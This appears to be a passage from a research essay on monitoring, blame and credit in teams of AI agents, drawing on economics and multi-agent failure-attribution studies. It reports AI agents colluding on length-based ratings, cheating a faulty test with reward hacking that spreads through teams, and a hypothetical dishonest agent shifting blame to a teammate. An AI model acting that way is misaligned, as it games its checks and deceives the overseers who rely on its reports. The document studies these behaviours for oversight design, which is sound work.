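| Both go by length, and half of the messages are long | 100% | 1 |

Copies with shared errors earn three times as much as two careful, independent raters, and so do raters who look only at length. The proof does not cover rating by length because it assumes that each rater can only report or distort its own honest judgment and has no outside signal, such as length, to coordinate on.

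Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. In one test with four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A smaller expert did better, with mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive. If a team trained on such scores, agents with the same weights would not need to agree to collude, because any update that teaches one copy to judge by length teaches all the others too.

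## Giving one member the job of watching the others

Peer rating gives every member a second job. An overseer can instead appoint one member as a monitor, who checks the others rather than producing. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the best-known case for this in 1972, when they argued that it explains why firms have bosses.

*Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2008) sets out the premises of Alchian and Demsetz's argument. Several people working together produce more than they could separately. Everyone can see the joint output, but no individual has a separate output to observe. Measuring each person's input is possible but costly. Paying for the joint output alone invites free-riding, so pay has to follow individual input, and somebody has to measure it. But measuring also benefits everyone, so members who share this task will free-ride on it too.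 Alchian and Demsetz concluded that one person should specialise in measuring, pay the others for their input, and keep whatever is left.

Keeping the remainder gives the monitor a reason to look for shirking, because shirking reduces the monitor's own income. Essential Scholars (2023) contrasts this monitor with the leaders of student groups that wrote research papers for a professor. Those leaders could not dismiss anyone, and confronting a shirker could mean conflict with students they would keep meeting, so they had little reason to look for shirking.

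### How much watching a team needs

Grosse and colleagues turned the argument into a game. Suppose each of four members has 10 tokens, which they can keep or put into a joint project that doubles them. If the team shares the proceeds equally, a token returns only 0.5 to the member who contributed it. Monitoring lets the team pay out a fraction p of the proceeds according to what each member put in, and the rest equally. A contributed token then returns

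2p + 0.5(1 − p)

This reaches 1 when p is one third. The team can therefore share two thirds of its proceeds equally and still make it worthwhile for everyone to contribute.

Members who have to buy this monitoring themselves face a new dilemma, because each wants to pay only if the others' payments fall just short of the price. They may all pay, or none of them may. A specialist avoids this problem but needs a fee. If the fee is 20% of the proceeds, each contributed token returns only 80% as much to the members, and p has to rise to one half. All four then contribute everything, the project yields 80, and the specialist and the four members receive 16 each. Each member is still 6 better off than if they had all kept their tokens.

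In the experiment, teams worked without monitoring, with monitoring by members and with monitoring by a specialist, then voted on which kind of monitoring to use. In four of the six versions, almost all teams successfully monitored themselves without hiring the specialist. Teams were more likely to hire one when monitoring cost members more than it cost the specialist, and especially when the rules gave members no stable way to share the task. Grosse and colleagues note that real worker-owned and profit-sharing firms tend to get more effort than average with fewer supervisors, the opposite of what Alchian and Demsetz's argument implies.

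The game makes the specialist's job easier by assuming that any monitoring the specialist pays for is accurate and that the specialist cannot lie about the result.

### Who watches the watcher

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, monitoring takes effort, and only the monitor knows whether they looked and what they saw. Once the work is done, a monitor who keeps what is left after wages gains by reporting that nobody worked, because each wage paid reduces what they keep. Like the outsider who breaks the budget in Holmström's scheme, this monitor can profit at the team's expense.

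Rahman opens with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if the bonus is for a clean till, he will always report that instead. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob now has to count the till to find out which answer will earn his wage.

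The same idea works when the monitor watches a person. In another example, the owner usually tells a worker, Friday, to work, but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk. The monitor, Robinson, gets paid only if his report matches the instruction. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "worked" without looking, and Friday would soon have no reason to work. The owner therefore has to accept some deliberate shirking to get effort from everybody else, although Rahman suggests that Friday could do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks.

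Suppose reading a report takes a checker effort equal to 1 point of reward, and the overseer plants an error in 10% of reports. The overseer gives the checker 2 points for approving a clean report and 15 for catching a planted error.

| What the checker does | From clean reports | From planted errors | Cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
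| Rejects everything unread | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reads every report | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 |

Reading beats blind approval only if

share of reports with a planted error × reward for catching one > cost of reading

The reward must exceed 10 at a planting rate of 10%, and 100 at a rate of 1%. If a careful checker misses a fifth of the planted errors, these thresholds rise to 12.5 and 125. Rahman proves that an owner can get as close as they like to having a team that always works and a monitor who hardly ever looks, but only by offering ever larger payments.

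Organisations used such tests long before Rahman analysed them. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, employers mix in images whose quality they already know.

The scheme's main weakness is collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner said, Robinson can send the right report without looking, and both can avoid work. Rahman shows that adding a second worker helps prevent this. The owner usually asks both workers to work, sometimes asks one to shirk, and never asks both to shirk. If Robinson gets one worker's instruction wrong, he pays a penalty to the other worker. If he gets both wrong, he pays a much larger penalty to both. The three make all the payments to one another, so the owner spends nothing.

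### Planted errors for a checking agent

A developer can apply Ann's method to the three-agent team by inserting an invented statistic into some of the writer's drafts before they reach the checker, then removing it before the report goes out. The overseer must be able to alter the draft and read the checker's verdict, but does not need the checker's tool log or a replay. Software can insert the error, so no agent knows about it or can warn the others. This is an advantage over Rahman's scheme, where Friday knows when he is part of a test.

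Planted errors can also be used to estimate how often a checker catches mistakes. If it catches 80 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably within about 8 percentage points of 80%, but only for errors like the planted ones. A checker trained on crude planted errors may learn to recognise those and still miss the mistakes that writers really make.

Ann's payment rule needs a change, though. If a cashier steals on a night when Ann took nothing, and Bob reports it, he loses his wage. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model, because the workers follow instructions, but AI writers make plenty of mistakes that nobody planted. An overseer who treats every unexpected warning as a false alarm will train the checker to keep quiet about real errors. It is better to investigate those warnings and reward the checker for the correct ones. Confirming an error at a named place in a report usually takes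 much less work than finding it.

Planted errors also let the overseer reward the checker separately from the producers. If the checker shares the report's score and the grader cannot recognise invented statistics, deleting one may make the report look thinner and lower everybody's reward, including the checker's. Rewarding the checker for every problem it flags would be no better, since it could flag problems in every paragraph. With planted errors, the overseer can reward the checker for being right and still reward the researcher and the writer based on the report.

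### Members who see the work before theirs

Some teams don't need a separate monitor because each member already sees the previous member's work. The writer reads the researcher's notes, and the checker reads the writer's draft. Strausz (1999) proved in *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* that if members work in sequence and learn what their predecessors did, a sharing rule can bring about the best efforts while paying out exactly what the team produces. Holmström's theorem rules this out for members who choose their efforts at the same time.

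For example, suppose a researcher and then a writer each choose an effort e at a cost of e²/2, and the output is the sum of their efforts. Output minus total cost is highest when both choose 1. If the output reaches 2, the researcher receives 1 and the writer receives the rest. If it falls short, the writer receives 0.5 and the researcher receives the rest.

If the researcher has put in 1, the writer can work and keep 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or do nothing and receive 0.5, so working is just as good as doing nothing. If the researcher has put in only 0.9, the writer would have to put in 1.1 to reach the target, which costs 0.605 and leaves 0.395. The writer does better to do nothing and take the 0.5. The output is then 0.9, and the researcher receives 0.4 for an effort that cost 0.405, losing 0.005 instead of netting 0.5.

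The overseer needs to see only the joint output, because the writer's response turns a small lapse by the researcher into a large and damaging shortfall. The writer never has to report anything, so it can't falsify a report. Strausz says that his rule still works when members have incomplete information about earlier actions, and that it withstands sabotage and coalitions.

This rule suits teams of AI agents that pass work from one agent to the next, particularly when their owners must split a fixed fee. A developer who can give every agent the full score needs it less. The rule also relies on the writer abandoning a job when the notes are slightly inadequate, and most developers would prefer a writer that fixes them.

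### Being seen by colleagues

Colleagues can also influence one another without any sharing rule. Supermarket cashiers can free-ride because customers avoid slow queues, which leaves faster colleagues with more work. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2009) used scanner records to measure how fast cashiers worked as colleagues started and finished their shifts. The data covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009).

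In Mas and Moretti's 2006 working paper, a 10% rise in the usual productivity of a cashier's colleagues went with a 1.7% rise in the cashier's own effort. Slower cashiers accounted for most of the gain. The layout of the registers helped to explain the gain, because cashiers sped up only when a fast colleague could see them. If they had simply been following a good example, the effect should have depended on whether they could see the colleague. The effect was also stronger between cashiers whose shifts often overlapped, which suggests that they cared about the opinions of people they would see again.

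Formal checks don't affect everyone either. Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) that varied how often an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees shirked more when the employer checked less, but many did not. Whether they did was related to how well they thought the employer treated them.

Some lenders try to create peer pressure by making borrowers liable for one another's loans. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, tested this in two trials with a bank in the Philippines. One trial removed group liability from existing groups, and the other randomly assigned villages to group or individual liability. J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines* reports a sample of 237 lending centres. Default did not rise under individual liability in either the short or the long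 run. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines* reports that the bank's overall profitability did not change, although borrowers released from group liability put less into voluntary savings.

Making borrowers liable for one another's failures to repay therefore added little here. But the groups kept their weekly meetings, so borrowers could still see who was paying, and the bank could see each person's repayments. An overseer who sees only a team's joint output cannot switch to individual liability as easily.

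Much of this may not apply to AI agents. They often shut down after one run, and in Malenfant's warning game they hardly changed their behavior when their messages carried their names. Monitoring agents is therefore more likely to work through rewards, instructions or repairs than through embarrassment.

### Teams told to look for a culprit

Detecting a bad teammate is useful only if the team can act on it. Heo, Kim and Suh tested this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), using a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which players chop, cook and serve soup together. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible, and could chat while they worked. In most conditions, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave in about 30% of its actions. The Reneger promised to do one thing and did another. The Misallocator did useful work that belonged to another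 agent. The Disruptor left half-finished ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed down the agents working after it.

Heo and colleagues also varied the instructions to the other agents. The weak prompt included instructions to point out bottlenecks and question the relevant teammate. The strong prompt added instructions to identify the agent causing the trouble and confront it. They ran 30 episodes for each combination of three kitchen layouts, two prompts and four team types (a healthy team and three with different kinds of bad teammate), for a total of 720 episodes.

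| Bad teammate | Episodes in which the team named it | Named with a diagnosis | Soups, weak prompt | Soups, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| None | | | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Teams named the Disruptor most often but recovered from it least. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request, such as asking for a tomato slice, without adding information. They noticed that the slice was missing but did not work out that it was on a distant table. A useful message both named the agent and described the problem, for example by telling the Reneger that the tomatoes were already in the pot and that the speaker would serve. The bad agent's behavior was fixed, so a team could recover only by working around it. Almost half of the corrections in the Reneger's teams came from agents changing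 their own plans.

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when they name the culprit and diagnose the problem in the same message. Their comparison of the three bad teammates only weakly supports this, because a fault that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around. Their test of the two prompts is stronger evidence about monitoring, since they assigned the prompts themselves. The strong prompt helped against the Disruptor and the Misallocator, but healthy teams served 37.5% fewer soups under it. Agents mistook ordinary delays for failures and accused innocent colleagues, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The high naming rates are also less impressive if teams readily blame innocent members.

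These figures allow a rough calculation of when suspicion pays. The strong prompt cost a healthy team 3.0 soups and gained a team with a Disruptor 2.1. If a fraction q of teams contains a Disruptor and the rest are healthy, the prompt is worthwhile when

2.1q > 3.0(1 − q)

so more than about 59% of teams would have to contain one. The exact threshold is uncertain. In another comparison with the weak prompt, the same model averaged 7.4 soups in healthy teams and 4.7 with a Disruptor, a smaller gap than the one in the table. The kitchen's time limit also makes interruptions unusually expensive, and a team writing a report could better afford them.

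Every agent in this study watched the others while it cooked. A specialist monitor would not have to stop cooking to complain, which supports Alchian and Demsetz's division of labor, but its complaints would still interrupt the cooks. An overseer can interrupt them less by looking for culprits only when the output disappoints. *Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) describes this pattern at Intel, where team members monitor one another. If a team's work does not perform as specified, the company can use the members' evaluations to identify unproductive employees, but it can give the evaluations less weight when the work is good.

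### Cheating that spreads after a monitor rejects it

Waiting for the output to disappoint is riskier when agents can cheat on the test of that output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

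Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

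Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record, 59 cheated too. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The label clearly affects copying, but so does the code itself. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example in the record that showed how to pass.

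When a monitor catches a cheat, removing the code from the record is safer than marking it as rejected, which leaves the method visible. Agents that have already seen the code may also need replacing. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% among those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

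Warnings helped most when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning about the faulty test and the rule cut that to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when it had no label. A monitor therefore has to act before the cheat passes an automatic test.

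Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the code of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 12% of agents were cheating when the honest agents Vaid had planted posted warnings, and 30% were cheating when those agents stayed silent.

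An overseer who tested each agent only alone would have missed most of those that later cheated in a group. An agent that cheats in the current run may also have learned the method from another agent's code, which the joint output does not reveal. If the overseer plants a cheat to test a checker, only the checker should see it, because some of the agents producing the work may copy it.

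## Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Some mistakes get past every monitor. When a report fails, the overseer has to decide which agent to repair, and usually several could be responsible. Suppose a client rejects the three-agent team's report because of a wrong figure. The researcher misread a table, the writer copied the figure from the notes, and the checker approved the draft. All three agents handled the figure, but not all of them were at fault.

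### Cause, decisive error and blame

An action is a cause of a failure if the failure depended on it. The simplest test of this, the but-for test, is whether the run would have succeeded without the action. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Blame also depends on what the agent knew and what its job was.

The writer's sentence passes the but-for test, since the report would have been fine without it. But if the writer's job was to write up the notes accurately, it acted correctly on false input, and rewriting its prompt would probably not prevent another such failure. The instructions to the AI judge in *VerifyMAS* (2026) exclude such agents unless their own actions also contributed to the failure.

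The researcher's misreading and the checker's approval were both decisive errors, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure. If the overseer wants to name only one agent, it would be the researcher under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because it erred first, and the checker under Chen and colleagues' rule, because it had the last chance to correct the error.

Suppose the writer also reversed the report's main recommendation, and the client would have rejected the report for either that or the wrong figure. Correcting only one mistake would not have prevented the rejection. Under the but-for test, neither agent is therefore responsible, even though each made a mistake serious enough to cause it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps go right too, which makes the researcher's earlier error decisive. In a real rerun,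 however, the writer might well reverse the recommendation again.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a wider test. An action counts as a cause if the outcome would have hinged on it after some other changes. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5. Any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter could reverse the result alone. Then k is 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

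In the report with two fatal mistakes, the researcher's error becomes critical only if the writer's is corrected, and vice versa, so the same formula gives each agent a degree of 1/2. In the original case, where the researcher erred and the checker missed it, each error was critical without any other change, so both agents have a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees are not shares of a total. They add up to 6 in the close vote and about 1.8 in the unanimous one.

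The result also depends on how much detail the overseer records. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the model of the event includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to zero. In a team of agents, one that sends a harmful edit after the report has gone out is in Billy's position.

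Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before it acted. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the writer expects 2% of the researcher's figures to be wrong, and any wrong figure it copies will make the report fail. Its degree of blame for copying a figure is then 0.02. But if the notes gave no source, and a careful writer would have put the risk at 40%, its blame by that standard is 0.4. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects but should have. To apply either standard, an overseer has to know what information the writer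 had when it wrote the sentence.

Teams add another difficulty because later agents react to earlier ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard put an antidote in it. The victim survives, but would die if the analyst kept the poison and removed the antidote, so a standard definition makes the antidote a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. An overseer makes a similar mistake by assuming that the checker would still have approved a figure unread if the researcher had marked it as doubtful, because the mark might have made the checker look.

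Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a definition that accounts for the information behind each action. They tested it on simulated rounds of a card game. In a version with 12 actions, most rounds had at least 13 causes of the result, because a cause can consist of several actions. Correcting for this problem and a related one changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

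Their formulas also prevent an agent from lowering its responsibility by making more mistakes. This can happen when a formula divides by the number of actions that would have to change. An agent whose three mistakes all need correcting can then get a degree of responsibility of 1/3, while an agent that made one fatal mistake gets 1.

### Asking a model to read the log

These definitions assume that somebody knows how the run would have gone if an agent had acted differently. In practice, a developer usually has only a log and must judge from it which agent was responsible. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a language model could make that judgment. Their data set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. One system, a hand-built team called Magentic-One, produced 58 of the runs. An algorithm assembled the other 126 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours choosing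 one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run.

GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was the best way to find the responsible agent, and it named the right one in 53.5% of cases. Going step by step was the best way to find the step where the mistake happened, and it was right in 14.2% of cases.

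Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would name the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time. The model was therefore much better than chance at identifying the agent, but only slightly better at identifying the step. On logs of more than 90 steps, its accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

A verdict that misses the exact step can still be useful. On the Magentic-One logs, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of cases, which spares a developer from reading most of the log. The verdicts were also more reliable in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, every method blamed the web-browsing agent most often, as did the experts. A developer could use that result to choose which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

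### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When logs leave out what each agent read. To find out how much this matters, Chen and colleagues built a second data set, TraceElephant (April 2026), with 220 failures from three systems. Each failure comes with a full trace and a working copy of the system. One system, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate members, supplied 44 of the failures.

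Three experts first labelled the failures independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed. Because the experts initially disagreed on some labels, an automatic method can hardly be expected to match every one.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for searching a trace and removed parts of the record to see how its accuracy changed.

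| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, prompts and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Adding either the agents' instructions or their inputs to the outputs didn't help much with naming the responsible agent, but adding both raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. This makes sense because the instructions show what an agent was supposed to do and the inputs show what it had to work with. An overseer needs to see the notes a writer received to tell whether it invented a figure or copied it. If a checker reviewed the writer's work, the overseer also needs the checker's instructions to decide whether it should have caught the error.

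Even the top row, the condition with the least information that Chen and colleagues tested, includes everything every agent wrote, so the 54% does not apply to an overseer who has only the joint output. For the figures in the table, the model was also given the correct answer to the task or told whether the code had passed its tests. Without that help, full traces gave 59.1% and 26.1%.

Replay improved accuracy by 3 points at identifying the decisive step, or about seven of the 220 failures, and by less than 1 point at identifying the responsible agent. The model listed up to three suspected mistakes. For each one, it restarted the run, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. This shows whether the team's behavior improves for a while, but an error is decisive only if correcting it would have made the whole run succeed. Chen and colleagues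 stopped each replay early because many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction might not make the task succeed.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's failures, accuracy at identifying the decisive step was 52% when that step came in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. A bad plan may look reasonable until much later, when a search fails or two results conflict. An overseer who looks only for visible breakdowns will therefore tend to blame the agents that carried out the plan, but planners and coordinators were responsible for 18% to 29% of the failures.

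### Better methods, same failures

By autumn 2026, researchers had more than doubled the accuracy of identifying the step that caused a failure in Who&When. The new methods trace how information moved through the run before looking for the source of the failure.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model list every suspicious step and draw a graph of which steps depended on which. The method picks a first suspect, then examines the steps just before and after it in the graph and estimates how much closer to the right answer the team would have come if each had been correct. A model predicts how the corrected run would have gone, so no agent runs again. The method found the right step in 53.2% of the runs from automatically assembled teams, using DeepSeek-R1, and in 24.1% of the Magentic-One runs, using GPT-5. The method is given the correct answer to the task, which an overseer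 often lacks.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace failures without using the correct answer. They work backwards from the step where the failure became visible, then forwards, marking where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. They also look separately for loops, in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

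With GPT-4o, their method found the right step in 50.0% of the runs from automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. It found the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1% of them, respectively. Most of the accuracy on steps came from tracing how errors spread. Without it, that accuracy fell to 13.5% and 1.7%. Looking for loops mattered mainly for the automatically assembled teams, where accuracy on steps fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without it.

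The lead over the previous best method is only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs. Both papers also rely on the same 184 failures, which have been public since 2025. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that made a plan or the one that carried it out. Such a rule can raise the score by matching the experts' habits, even if those habits would be wrong for another team.

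### More than one culprit

Nearly all of these scores assume that each failure has one responsible agent and one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption directly, and it failed. Three experts were asked to mark every step that helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one.

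Some of this disagreement is about what the team should have done. If one expert thinks the team should have searched the web first, and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will blame different steps. Experts may also disagree because one of them missed something in a long log, and the percentages don't show how much disagreement comes from each cause.

Experts agree more when they have to choose one main error. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs, and at least two agreed in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the coding runs. So people may largely agree on the worst mistake while disagreeing about the others.

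When In and colleagues asked models the same question several times, the resulting rankings of suspicious steps were much closer to the experts' rankings than random ones were. They conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are. This is partly fair, since a model that names a step two experts also suspected has not failed completely. But their score gives credit for a roughly correct ranking, so it does not show that a model can identify the one step a developer most needs to fix.

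Choosing the earliest error can also lead to blaming the wrong step or agent. An agent may waste half of its budget early in a run and misread an instruction later. In *TRAJDEBUG*, the waste counts as the critical error only if it plausibly prevented the agent from avoiding the later mistake. The agent that took the faulty step may not be the one responsible for the failure, so *LongRCA Bench* (2026) scores the responsible role and the first faulty step separately. *ASCon* (2026) replaces the single responsible agent with a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of mistake.

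Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility to teams that solve school mathematics problems. Several solvers work on each problem, an aggregator combines their answers, and a verifier checks the result. Du and Chen planted single faults and found a solver and the aggregator jointly responsible in 138 of 145 failures, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the failure if carried out. They had expected most failures to have a single culprit. They also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, a verifier or coordinator said nothing during the decisive error and was not labeled responsible. However, they identified these agents by their roles, so some may have had no chance to notice the error.

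Their method assesses separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether breaking it made a difference. In the original example, the researcher and the checker both broke a duty and helped cause the failure, while the writer helped cause it without breaking a duty. A second checker that approved a flawless chapter without reading it would have broken a duty without causing anything. A verdict that names only one agent cannot show these differences.

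Whoever writes the agents' duties largely decides who is to blame. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causes the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. This also makes their comparison with other methods less impressive. Their method had less than a third of the error of an ordinary AI judge, but they measured error against answers based on their own definition.

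The ordinary judges made a more basic mistake when Du and Chen gave them simulated accidents that nobody had caused. They named a culprit every time, although they had been told they could answer "none". The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, and newer models may be more likely to answer "none" in such cases. An overseer can easily test a judge for this fault by including some blameless failures among the cases.

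Agents can also arrange for another agent to take the blame. Suppose a dishonest writer inserts an error only when the researcher's notes are present, and cites the notes as its reason. The researcher is then a real cause of the failure, because the error would not have occurred without its notes. Du and Chen prove that their method never finds an agent culpable on this basis if the agent kept to its duties. The proof requires signed records and a system that the overseer can rerun exactly. An agent that follows all its duties can still make an honest mistake, however, and the method can't catch all such mistakes, because no standard based only on the record can do so without also condemning some agents that kept to their duties.

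An overseer with an incomplete record has to decide whether uncertainty should count against the agents. In their earlier work on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should never receive more blame just because the overseer does not fully know how the agents behave. They base this principle on the legal idea that letting ten guilty people escape is better than punishing one innocent person. Following the principle leaves more of the failure unexplained. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically also more sensitive to gaps in the overseer's knowledge.

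### When the fault lies with the group

Some failures have no single agent at fault, so even a complete record would not identify one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, and attributes it to the participating agents together. The two agents that wrote and read dates in different formats are a small example, since each followed a sensible convention.

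The philosopher Christian List has long argued that some groups are agents in their own right. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List says that a group agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. Unlike a crowd moving through a square, a company can meet these conditions, and a team of AI agents with a shared plan, a goal and a set of tools might as well.

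List cares about this because of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A company may do harm that nobody can trace to any particular employee or manager, and many legal systems respond by holding the company itself liable. List suggests corporate liability as a template for AI systems but doubts that everything carries over. For instance, a court can take a company's assets, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a team of AI agents.

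Chen and colleagues found that correcting a single step often could not fix a badly designed system, which supports part of this view. Du and Chen's duties also support it. If no agent on the team was assigned to check figures against their sources, then no agent neglected that duty, and whoever designed the team is at fault.

But liability determines who pays for the harm, while a developer has to decide what to change. Knowing that "the team failed" doesn't help with that, because even when nobody is at fault, the developer must edit a particular prompt, tool or handover. For the two agents with different date formats, the developer could change either agent or, better, add one line about dates to the shared instructions. The developer should look for an easy change that will prevent the most future failures, which may not be a change to the agent that deserves the most blame.

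Degrees of responsibility can help with this before anything fails. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a report succeeded because one checker caught a serious error, that checker has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the success, so the report would have failed if the checker had missed the error. If two checkers had each caught it independently, both would have a degree of 1/2, and the report would still have succeeded if one of them had missed it.

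## Dividing credit when a team is trained on a shared reward

Training requires a reward for every agent after every run, successful or not, whereas an auditor looks for the agent responsible for one failed run. The simplest option is to give every agent the team's score, which is called a shared reward.

### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities in four steps:

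1. The team attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because of the random draws.
2. A grader scores each attempt.
3. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program changes the model's weights so that messages from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and messages from attempts with a negative one become less likely.

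Suppose the three-agent team writes the same report four times and scores 90, 80, 80 and 70. The average is 80, so the advantages, meaning each score minus the average, are +10, 0, 0 and −10. Under a shared reward, every message in the first attempt gets +10, including the checker's "approved", even if the checker read nothing. GRPO, the most common training method of this kind, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores.

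On average, a shared reward does not encourage coasting. If reading the draft raises the score by 5 points, attempts in which the checker reads it will score 5 points higher on average than attempts in which it doesn't, and training will gradually make reading more common. As long as training does not penalize agents for the tokens they use, each agent gets the full benefit of its effort, so the main problem with a shared reward is noise rather than the free-riding in Holmström's theorem.

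### One agent in a hundred

Suppose a team has 100 agents. In each run, every agent independently works or coasts with equal probability, and each one that works adds 2 points to the team's score. Each agent's choice adds 1 to the variance of the score, for a total of 100, so a single agent accounts for 1% of the variance.

The score typically varies by 10 points from run to run, while the agent's own choice changes it by 2. It takes about 400 runs before the gap in average score between runs where the agent works and runs where it coasts is twice as large as the gap's typical error. In a team of three, about 8 runs are enough. These errors partly average out over many small training steps, but training will often make an agent less likely to work hard after it did so in an unlucky run.

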